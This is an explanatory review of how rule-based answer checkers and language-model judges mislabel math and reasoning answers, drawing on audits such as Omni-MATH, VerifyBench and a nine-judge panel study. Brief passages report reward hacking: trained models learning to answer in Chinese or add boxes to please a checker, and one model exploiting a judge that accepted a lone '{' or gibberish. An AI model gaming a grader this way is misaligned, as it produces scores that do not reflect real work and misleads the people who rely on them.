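Xin's September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested answer checkers without human graders by rewriting reference answers. Some rewrites cannot change the meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning 1/2 into 12/24, so a checker that rejects one has made a false reject. Other rewrites do change the meaning, for example by adding one to the answer, and a checker that accepts one of those has made a false accept.

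Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them generated to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Xin tested two settings of Math-Verify, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line of code, and a cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra. These four configurations returned 307,420 verdicts in total. Xin scored each one only on the forms within its scope. The last column below compares all four on the same 31,266 rewrites, using values calculated from the published rejection rates.

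| Configuration | Rewrites in scope | Accepted in scope | No verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% | 87% |
| Three-level cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% | 42% |

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% compares results with different scopes, although Xin describes it as a spread on identical inputs. On the same rewrites, the string normaliser no longer scores highest because it rejects every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set. Without the generated answers, the range within scope is narrower, from 57.5% to 88.3%. The choice of checker makes a large difference in all of these comparisons.

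The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. At least 46% of those disagreements involve forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle, so the figure partly reflects misuse of that setting. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default combines both settings. Hugging Face recommends using plain expressions alone only when the reference answers are simple numbers. Based on the published figures, at least one of the two settings accepted about 86% of the rewrites, which gives a rough idea of how many the combination might accept.

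### Full stops, crashes and large numbers

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures. That setting accepted the LaTeX form of 1/2 but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, and that most of it would be easy to fix.

That share depends heavily on the mix of rewrites, half of which changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but sets made up only 2% of the test. According to Hugging Face's documentation, LaTeX must be inside markers such as dollar signs or a box. The examples Xin prints have no such markers, so a full stop may cause fewer rejections when a model boxes its answer.

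The cascade crashed while reading 12.7% of the rewrites, including every unreduced fraction and every set, and accepted all the rest. Xin reports crashes separately from rejections because otherwise a program that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have correctly rejected them all.

The effect of a crash depends on the code that calls the checker. If that code treats a missing verdict as "wrong", 12/24 becomes a false reject. If it discards the response, the benchmark loses a solution without adding a wrong label.

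The cascade also consistently accepts wrong answers that are very close to the reference, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-accept rate on these off-by-one answers was 16.0%, but the rate on another benchmark would depend on how many of its reference answers are that large.

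A tighter tolerance would fix this but also reject more answers that have been rounded. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for another checker, gives a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion. That setting rejects 10,001, but it also rejects 0.33333 for 1/3. No single tolerance suits both counts, which must be exact, and measurements, which people normally round.

Xin excluded some formats from the error rates because checkers legitimately treat them differently. When the answer was still inside its LaTeX box, the string normaliser accepted none of the rewrites, because it is designed to run after another program has extracted the answer. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of them. These count as design differences, but a builder who combines incompatible programs will still get false rejects.

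Models do not produce the 43 rewrites equally often, so the audit's rates are not estimates of how often a checker errs on real solutions. Xin also did not measure how checker errors affect any model's score.

### Error rates on models' own answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three checkers on model-written solutions. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's decisions, 200 of them outside mathematics, and agreed closely with it (Cohen's kappa = 0.93).

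The table shows each program's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column comes from a separate set of general science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

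From these results, Gupta and Joshi report an average precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for mathematics. Verl's checker, which mostly compares strings, had the lowest average recall and Math-Verify the highest. In one false reject, the reference answer was π/4 and the model gave the same angle as 45°. Recall was also lower for stronger generators, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A builder who switches to a newer generator may therefore get more false rejects from the same checker.

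Science answers can include units and words. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the work done in pushing a box. The reference answer was 4.9 J, and a rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity.

Rule-based checkers do much worse on problems chosen for their awkward answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 750 responses to 250 such problems. Recall was 38.6% for Math-Verify called directly, and 10.1% and 68.4% for the other two checkers. Precision stayed above 96% for all three.

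In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest count of false rejects. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems and graded them with a checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models then reviewed 226,000 rejected responses and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these and found one mistake. Since both models had to agree, the true share could be higher.

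The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistakes, which differs from the false-reject rate. Four solutions to each of 250,000 problems make about a million solutions. If the checker rightly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000, then it rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct solutions, or 10%. (The rate would be somewhat higher if many responses had no boxed answer, because the review left those out.) The 10% rate agrees well with the recall Huang and colleagues measured. The 38.5% is much larger because the generator was usually right, as in the earlier example of easy problems.

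The most common cause of these false rejects was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The exact order is uncertain because a language model sorted the rejects into categories. But this ranking differs from Xin's, where whitespace and punctuation dominated, and is a better guide to what a builder will see in practice.

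### When the "worse" response is correct

Suppose one solution to a problem ends in 1/2 and another in 0.5, and the checker accepts only the first. If the benchmark's builder pairs them, the preference label reflects only the difference in notation. If 10% of the pairs were like this, two reward models that never made a mathematical error could score 100% and 90%, because one rated fractions higher and the other rated decimals higher.

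Models readily learn what a checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe one model that learned during training to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English, and others that learned to add a box for Math-Verify. A reward model trained on pairs from the same checker could learn to favor the same habits and score higher on the benchmark as a result.

Land and Bikel's audit may miss many of these pairs, because strong models are unlikely to reject a label consistently when both responses are right.

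False rejects also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight solutions to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the reference answer is a phrase that no solution repeats, the checker rejects every solution and the problem is excluded because it has no "better" response. The damage comes from problems where some correct solutions match the expected format and others don't. In benchmarks with several worse responses per problem, clustering means that fewer sets contain a correct "worse" response than if errors were random, but the affected sets may contain two or three.

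### Letting a judge review the rejections

Programs are usually right when they accept an answer, but they reject too many correct ones. A common remedy is to have a language model check whether each rejected answer is equivalent to the reference answer. The program's acceptances stand, which saves most of the compute needed to run the model on every answer.

Huang and colleagues added several judges to Math-Verify in this way. On Skywork-OR1, their hardest math dataset, the results depended heavily on the judge.

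| Checker on Skywork-OR1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| With general-verifier | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The first judge is a small general-purpose model, and nearly half of the answers it restored were wrong. The second, general-verifier, is the same size, but Ma and colleagues trained it for this task on Gemini's verdicts. Its performance varies across datasets. When used alone on Tao and colleagues' awkward answers, it had a recall of 49.5% and a precision of 89.3%, both lower than the best rule-based checker's.

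The gains in reinforcement learning have been modest. Adding the small general-purpose judge raised a model's average score on six test sets from 55.0% to 57.3% and took 25.7% more training time. Xu and colleagues trained their own judge, TinyV, which added about 6% overhead to training. It raised one model's average from 51.8% to 54.5%, but nearly all of the gain came from a test set they had built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three sets, the score changed by about one point at most. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

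A model trained against a judge can also learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to be more accurate, then used it to train another model. After about 450 steps, that model began exploiting the judge's willingness to accept a lone "{" or a string of gibberish. This matters less for a benchmark, because the models that generate its solutions normally haven't been trained against the judge that labels them.

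The effect of the second stage on labels follows from simple arithmetic. As before, ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ are the program's false-reject and false-accept rates. Let h be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge restores, and m the share of rightly rejected answers that it restores by mistake. The combined rates are

false rejects: ρ⁻(1 − h)  and  false accepts: ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺)m.

Restoring rejected answers can only reduce false rejects and increase false accepts. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the rejected answers are wrong. In the earlier example, the program rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Suppose the judge restores 60% of the false rejects and 5% of the wrong solutions. The generator is right 80% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones.

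| Share of labels that are wrong | Easy: "better" | Easy: "worse" | Hard: "better" | Hard: "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.6% | 29% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Judge restores answers | 1.8% | 15% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Builder drops what the judge would restore | 0.6% | 15% | 17% | 0.5% |

On easy problems, the judge halves the number of correct solutions among the "worse" responses with little downside. On hard problems, it more than doubles the share of "better" responses that are wrong. The program has rejected 88 wrong solutions for every correct one on these problems, so a judge that accepts even 5% of the wrong ones will add more wrong solutions than correct ones.

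The method in the last row avoids this trade-off by discarding any response on which the program and the judge disagree. A benchmark builder can do this, but a training run needs a reward for every solution. This filtering keeps the program's precision for the "better" responses and removes many of the false rejects from the "worse" ones. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in this way for JudgeBench. The method biases the selection, since the discarded responses often have unusual answer formats.

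Neither version catches the program's false accepts, because the judge never sees an answer the program has accepted, such as 10,001. Both versions also accept invalid reasoning that ends in the right number. They usually miss wrong reference answers too, as JudgeBench's two checks could. But judges sometimes depart from the reference, and the two models that reviewed Xu and colleagues' rejected responses found three problems whose reference answers were wrong.

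## Omni-MATH: model judges that are given the reference answer

Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, has many reference answers in forms that fixed rules can't compare reliably. In *OMNI-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) sorted 200 of the set's reference answers by format and found that 26% were text, functions or several formulas together. They therefore had GPT-4o compare each solution with the reference answer, and they released a small model, Omni-Judge, as a cheaper substitute.

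The choice of grader made a large difference. Gao and colleagues graded o1-mini's solutions to all 4,428 problems with both GPT-4o and a rule-based checker. GPT-4o accepted 545 solutions that the checker rejected, about a fifth of everything it accepted. The checker accepted 66 that GPT-4o rejected, including 30 where it had failed to extract either answer and matched two empty strings.

### Agreement with GPT-4o and accuracy

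Omni-Judge is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Gao and colleagues trained on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. On solutions to new problems, it agreed with GPT-4o 91.3% of the time. That figure measures how well Omni-Judge imitates GPT-4o, so it falls when Omni-Judge correctly rejects an answer that GPT-4o wrongly accepted.

Agreement with GPT-4o can be used to estimate Omni-Judge's accuracy only if GPT-4o's accuracy is known. Gao and colleagues had graduate students grade 100 solutions, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs on 98. When two yes-or-no judges disagree, exactly one is right, so Omni-Judge's accuracy can differ from its agreement rate by at most GPT-4o's error rate. If GPT-4o errs on 2% of solutions, Omni-Judge is right on between 89% and 93%. Omni-Judge was right on 86 of the 100 graded solutions, which fits that range given a margin of error of about 7 points.

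This human check was narrow. The 100 solutions came from three models available in 2024. The students were told to rely mostly on the reference answers, so a wrong reference answer would not have counted against either judge.

High agreement is also easier to reach when the solver is weak. Mathstral 7B solved about 19% of the problems, so a judge that rejected every solution would have agreed with GPT-4o on about 81% of them, compared with 95.8% for Omni-Judge. Llama 3.1 70B solved 24%, and Omni-Judge's agreement on its solutions was 82.2%, only about six points better than rejecting everything.

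### Problems that no reference answer can settle

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) re-audited both the problems and the judge. A mathematician read all 4,428 problem statements twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%), for instance by restoring missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with one exact answer. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 came with a picture, 54 ask for an estimate and 25 have some other defect, such as being duplicates. A few have more than one tag.

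One of the estimation problems asks how many integers up to a million are "almost-square", meaning the product of two integers of similar size. The contest awarded 25 points for the exact count, 130,348, and fewer for estimates further away. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned 18.4 points, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it differed from the reference answer.

Both judges also penalised replies that correctly identified a problem as broken. On 28 of the 61 picture problems, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information needed to answer, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the information was missing. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 that served as the second judge, marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. In a preference benchmark, an honest reply like this would be labelled the "worse" response, even if the "better" one was a lucky guess.

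### Five models, two rankings

Ballon and colleagues then had five models solve the 4,181 untagged problems and graded every answer with both judges.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

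Gemini 3 Pro ranked third under Omni-Judge and first under GPT-5 mini. The ranking changed because the gap between the judges varied by model. The gap was widest on the hardest quarter of the problems for all five models, and it was wider in calculus and algebra than in other subjects.

The similar scores for GPT-5 are misleading because the judges gave different verdicts on 338 of its answers, or 8%. These disagreements went both ways and mostly cancelled out. The 1.1-point difference in scores is about 44 answers. If both judges graded every answer, GPT-5 mini must have accepted about 191 that Omni-Judge rejected, and Omni-Judge must have accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

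### A hundred disagreements

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. They found dataset errors in 14 of them, where 11 reference answers were wrong or incomplete and three problem statements were ambiguous. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

The 96.4% applies only to disagreements between the judges, although Ballon and colleagues sometimes write as if it described all of Omni-Judge's verdicts. With the dataset errors included, Omni-Judge was wrong in about 86 of the 100 cases and GPT-5 mini in about 12. Scaled up to all 338 disagreements, that is about 290 errors for Omni-Judge (7% of GPT-5's answers) and 40 for GPT-5 mini (1%). Both totals are minimums because they exclude answers that both judges graded incorrectly.

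Omni-Judge therefore seems to be about as accurate as it was in 2024, while the models it grades have changed. An error rate of 7% did little harm when scores on Omni-MATH ranged from 14% to 61%, but it can easily change the ranking of five models that are within about 12 points of each other.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of the errors in each direction. If Omni-Judge was wrong in 86% of the disagreements in each direction, it made about 126 false accepts and 164 false rejects. GPT-5 gave about 650 wrong answers, so Omni-Judge would have accepted nearly a fifth of them and rejected about 5% of the correct ones. If a builder used these verdicts as labels, about 4% of the accepted solutions would be wrong and 24% of the rejected solutions would be correct. As in the earlier example of easy problems, most of the mislabelled solutions would be among the "worse" responses.

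### Easy and hard equivalences

Some of Omni-Judge's errors were elementary. In a problem about the height of a cone, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number. Omni-Judge rejected the answer and attributed the supposed difference to a mistake in GPT-5's equations. An answer checker that subtracts one expression from the other would find that they are equal.

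In another case, the reference answer and GPT-5's answer were two formulas that look unrelated:

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)  and  ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉.

Each term in the sum is the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1, with i running from 1 to n, and the brackets in the second formula mean rounding up. Both formulas give 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 14 for n from 1 to 6, which suggests they are equal but doesn't prove it.

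The proof is short. The odd number 2i − 1 is the smaller of the two as long as 3i ≤ n + 2. If this holds for exactly the first k terms, those terms add up to k². The remaining terms count down from n − k to 1 and add up to (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2. If n is a multiple of 3, say 3m, then k = m and the total is m² + m(2m + 1) = 3m² + m, which equals n(n + 1)/3. The same calculation works when n is one or two more than a multiple of 3, and rounding up matters only when n is one more.

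GPT-5 mini correctly accepted this answer, but Omni-Judge did not. The two mathematicians needed a proof to settle the case and consulted several language models while working on it. A reference answer makes grading easier, but comparing another answer with it can still be a mathematical problem.

### When the stored answer is incomplete

One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all the positive pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), of which there are infinitely many. Neighbouring terms form solutions in two sequences, one starting 1, 2 and the other 1, 3, where each later term is five times the previous term minus the one before that. The first sequence begins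 1, 2, 9, 43.

The stored solution proved that a pair with the smallest possible sum must contain a 1, then wrongly assumed the same of every pair that solves the problem.

GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct, rejected GPT-5's answer because it included extra pairs, such as (9, 2). Omni-Judge accepted the answer because it contained the four reference pairs. That verdict was right but the reasoning was unsound, since the same test would accept an answer that added false solutions to those four pairs. In a preference benchmark, GPT-5 mini's verdict could reverse a label by ranking the four-pair answer above the complete one.

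Gao and colleagues took some precautions against wrong reference answers. They kept problems from an online forum only if at least three answers had been posted and all of them agreed, and two annotators compared each problem with its forum thread. A later check of 150 of these problems found that 146 had correct answers. If that rate holds for all 888 forum problems, about 24 have wrong answers. Most of the other problems came with official solutions.

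### What a sample of disagreements leaves out

The mathematicians did not sample the 3,843 answers on which the two judges agreed. When GPT-5 is right and the reference answer is wrong, both judges should reject GPT-5's answer, so most such cases are probably among those 3,843. The 11 faulty reference answers found among 100 disagreements are therefore weak evidence of how common such faults are. Estimating that would require a separate sample of the answers on which the judges agreed.

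GPT-5 mini also comes from the same company as GPT-5, so it might be more likely to accept GPT-5's mistakes. The scores don't suggest favouritism, since GPT-5 mini scored GPT-5 one point higher than Omni-Judge did and Gemini more than six points higher. But the audit would have missed any GPT-5 mistake that both judges accepted. The mathematicians also consulted GPT-5, among other models, on hard cases.

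The new ranking is less well supported than the conclusion about Omni-Judge, because it depends mainly on Gemini's 6.5-point gain and the mathematicians examined only GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was probably also at fault in most of the disagreements over Gemini's answers, but nobody has checked.

### Which way judges err

*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of judges, built from university coursework, that measures false accepts and false rejects separately. The test uses 271 problems that experts considered hard to grade, each solved once by four models. A program that checks whether expressions are equal confirmed about 60% of the 1,084 solutions as correct, and experts labelled the rest. Each judge saw the problem, the reference answer and one solution.

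The last two columns below give F1 scores on solutions by two of the four models. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and the version here gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

| Judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | F1 on Llama 3.1 8B's solutions | F1 on Qwen2.5 72B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 11.4% | 8.6% | 94.4 | 86.1 |
| o3-mini | 9.8% | 11.0% | 93.2 | 87.7 |
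| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.8% | 22.7% | 87.1 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.2% | 10.8% | 81.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 29.9% | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 37.5% | 77.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 33.2% | 19.1% | 77.3 | 69.3 |

These judges err in different directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected more than a third of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math accepted a third of the wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 accepted few wrong solutions, so the ones it accepted would make reliable "better" responses in a preference dataset, but its rejections would be a poor source of "worse" responses.

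GPT-4o correctly judged about 77% of these solutions, compared with 98% in the human check for Omni-MATH. University coursework is not harder than Olympiad mathematics, so the rate is probably lower because Chernyshev and colleagues deliberately chose problems that are hard to grade.

Every judge in the table did better on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, than on those by Qwen2.5 72B. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges without a reference answer miss more of a strong model's errors. Part of the difference could come from the two models' different shares of correct solutions, which affect F1. Judges did not clearly favour their own solutions; GPT-4o, for example, scored 77.5 on its own and 77.4 overall.

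### VerifyBench and its hard set

*VERIFYBENCH* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers general and logical reasoning as well as mathematics. It has 1,000 questions with reference answers, each paired with one correct and one wrong response, labelled by at least two people. To build a second set, VerifyBench-Hard, the team ran five judges on about 1.45 million responses and picked out cases where the judges split three to two. People then labelled a sample of these, and 1,000 remained in the final set. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a method for improving judges, still used both sets as tests in August 2026.

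| Judge or checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 71.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.15% | 86.60% |
| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.60% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.25% | 54.70% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0% | 70.9% |

Of the 1,000 responses in the hard set, 709 are wrong, so GPT-4o did only slightly better than a judge that rejects everything. Math-Verify beats GPT-4o on this set, probably because it rejects more responses.

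Yan and colleagues attribute the high share of wrong responses to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. That is plausible but hard to confirm from the share alone, because the share also depends on how many of the 1.45 million responses were wrong.

The selection method also lowers some judges' scores. For each contested response, at least two of the five judges used to select it were wrong, so the five could not have averaged more than 60% accuracy on these responses when Yan and colleagues made the selection. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B were among the five. Qwen3-32B matches gpt-oss-120b on VerifyBench but trails it by 16 points on the hard set, and some of that gap probably comes from the selection method.

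On the ordinary set, judges had the most trouble with answers that can take many forms. GPT-4o was right on 94.8% of numerical answers overall, but on only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations. Judges often rejected correct answers that listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

Yan and colleagues also tested judges without the reference answers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most of the other models lost between 5 and 18 points. The reference answer helps, but Gupta and Joshi report that some judges can still be led to accept responses with no real content.

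### Principia VerifyBench: where a judge and a program disagree

Some answers are mathematical objects such as matrices, sets or piecewise functions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used o3 and Math-Verify to compare such answers with the reference answers. They sampled 100 cases in which only o3 accepted the answer and 100 in which only Math-Verify did. Two people labelled each case, and the 168 on which they agreed became Principia VerifyBench.

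The labels matched o3's verdict in 94.05% of cases and Math-Verify's in the remaining 5.95%. The published precision and recall imply that o3 wrongly accepted five answers and wrongly rejected five. They also imply that Math-Verify was wrong in 88 of the 93 cases where it alone accepted the answer, which is surprising because programs that compare answers are usually right when they accept one.

The sampling explains much of the contrast, because a program can be right in 99% of its acceptances and still be wrong in nearly all of those that a good judge disputes. But the result shows that sending only a program's rejections to a judge isn't always safe when the answers are complicated.

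The sample can't be used to estimate how accurate o3 is on ordinary answers, because it leaves out every answer on which o3 and Math-Verify agreed. As with Omni-MATH, the judge and the models being tested also came from the same developer, since OpenAI released both o3 and the models that wrote the answers, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b as a judge, it had the highest agreement with the human labels, 95.24%, but some of the answers it judged were its own.

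A judge that usually agrees with human labels can still make a harmful kind of error, which is accepting wrong answers. The small judge general-verifier matched the human labels in 82.7% of cases, but about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. When Aggarwal and colleagues used it to reward a model during training on problems with complex answers, the model's average score fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. The score rose to 31.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and to 16.3% with Math-Verify. The experiment doesn't establish that false accepts caused the drop, but it shows that agreement on a small test set is a weak guide to how a judge will perform in use.

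A single judge's verdicts can also contradict each other. Aggarwal and colleagues created reference answers for about 249,000 training problems by sampling eight solutions to each and taking the majority answer. To count matching answers, they had gpt-oss-120b compare them in pairs. It sometimes judged answer A equal to B and B equal to C, but A different from C. They corrected such conflicts with a fixed rule and required at least five of the eight answers to match.

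### Newer judges and simpler answers

Most judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a newer judge, GPT-5.5, with a strict grading program. Of the answers that GPT-5.5 accepted and the program rejected, about 68% were correct or had a faulty reference answer. The remaining third presumably includes most of GPT-5.5's false accepts. The program made no false accepts in a sample of 400, which puts its false-accept rate below about 0.75%. However, it misgraded an estimated 8.7% of all responses by rejecting correct answers or relying on a faulty reference. For contest problems with whole-number answers, that estimate was 0.7%.

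Judges also make few errors on whole numbers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-5 graded answers against the reference. It agreed with fixed rules on 99.31% of 70,431 responses with whole-number answers. In the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules 351 times and stricter 132 times. *KCSAT-ML* interprets this as no systematic tendency, but a ratio of nearly three to one is far too uneven to be chance. Some of the apparent leniency may come from the rules extracting the wrong number. Either way, disagreements are so rare that a builder gains little by replacing a program with a judge for whole-number answers.

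## A panel of nine judges: how far models share their errors

Developers often poll several models and take the majority verdict, so that the other judges can outvote one that is wrong. The argument for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. On a yes-or-no question, independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach 78% as a panel of three, 90% as a panel of nine and 98% as a panel of 25.

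Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models from different developers did better than a single large judge on six datasets. But a panel can beat one judge and still do far worse than it would if its judges' errors were independent. Kohli (2026) measured that shortfall in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Kohli then repeated the test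 on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as little as the panel's does. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ (phi). The variance of their average error is then v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while for n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

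n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI the average correlation between two judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to 1.95 votes and a hundred to 2.52, and no panel of any size could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

This number describes averages and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. To get that accuracy, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high annotator disagreement. Kohli then simulated judges with the same confusion rates that voted independently on every item.

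| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

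The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. This is compatible with the earlier success of panels, because a panel can still beat its average member. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. Finding the best judge takes labelled items, and a builder who doesn't know which judge is best still gains something from a vote.

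Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. That result may not hold for mathematics, where a judge usually has to work through the problem to assess a solution.

### When all nine agree

A unanimous verdict is less safe than builders often assume. On MNLI, the nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label.

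Filtering for unanimity can even make labels worse. Suppose nine judges each err on 10% of solutions, all making the same mistake on 5% and otherwise erring independently. The majority verdict is then wrong on 5.0% of solutions. If the builder keeps only solutions on which all nine agree, 7.9% of the remaining labels are wrong, because the filter removes more than a third of the solutions but none of the shared mistakes. Kohli's judges were a less extreme case, and their unanimous verdicts were far more accurate than their majority verdicts overall.

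The judges' errors overlap partly because all judges err more on hard items. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to this, or 13.5% when dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But these levels are based on how much people disagreed, and an item can be easy for people and hard for language models, so difficulty probably accounts for more of the shortfall than these figures suggest. A wrong label does the same damage whether the judges shared a misconception or all found the item hard, so the distinction matters little to someone using the verdicts as labels.

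### Disputed answers and wrong labels

Some of the "errors" that the judges share are reasonable minority opinions, because a sentence pair in MNLI can have more than one defensible reading and the majority of 100 annotators may be a narrow one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Of these, 36 were among the third of items that people disagreed on most, and on average 35% of the annotators had given the panel's answer.

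Disputed items don't fully explain the judges' shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.30 between their errors.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because it measures their errors against the majority of the same group of annotators.

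RewardBench has fixed labels, but wrong ones would also make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. If a label is wrong and all nine judges answer correctly, all nine are marked wrong on the same item. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge erred independently on 5% of items, two judges' measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33, and the nine judges would appear to be worth 2.5 independent votes. The 3% is realistic for RewardBench as a whole, since Land and Bikel's audit flagged 4% of its items, though very few of those were reasoning items.

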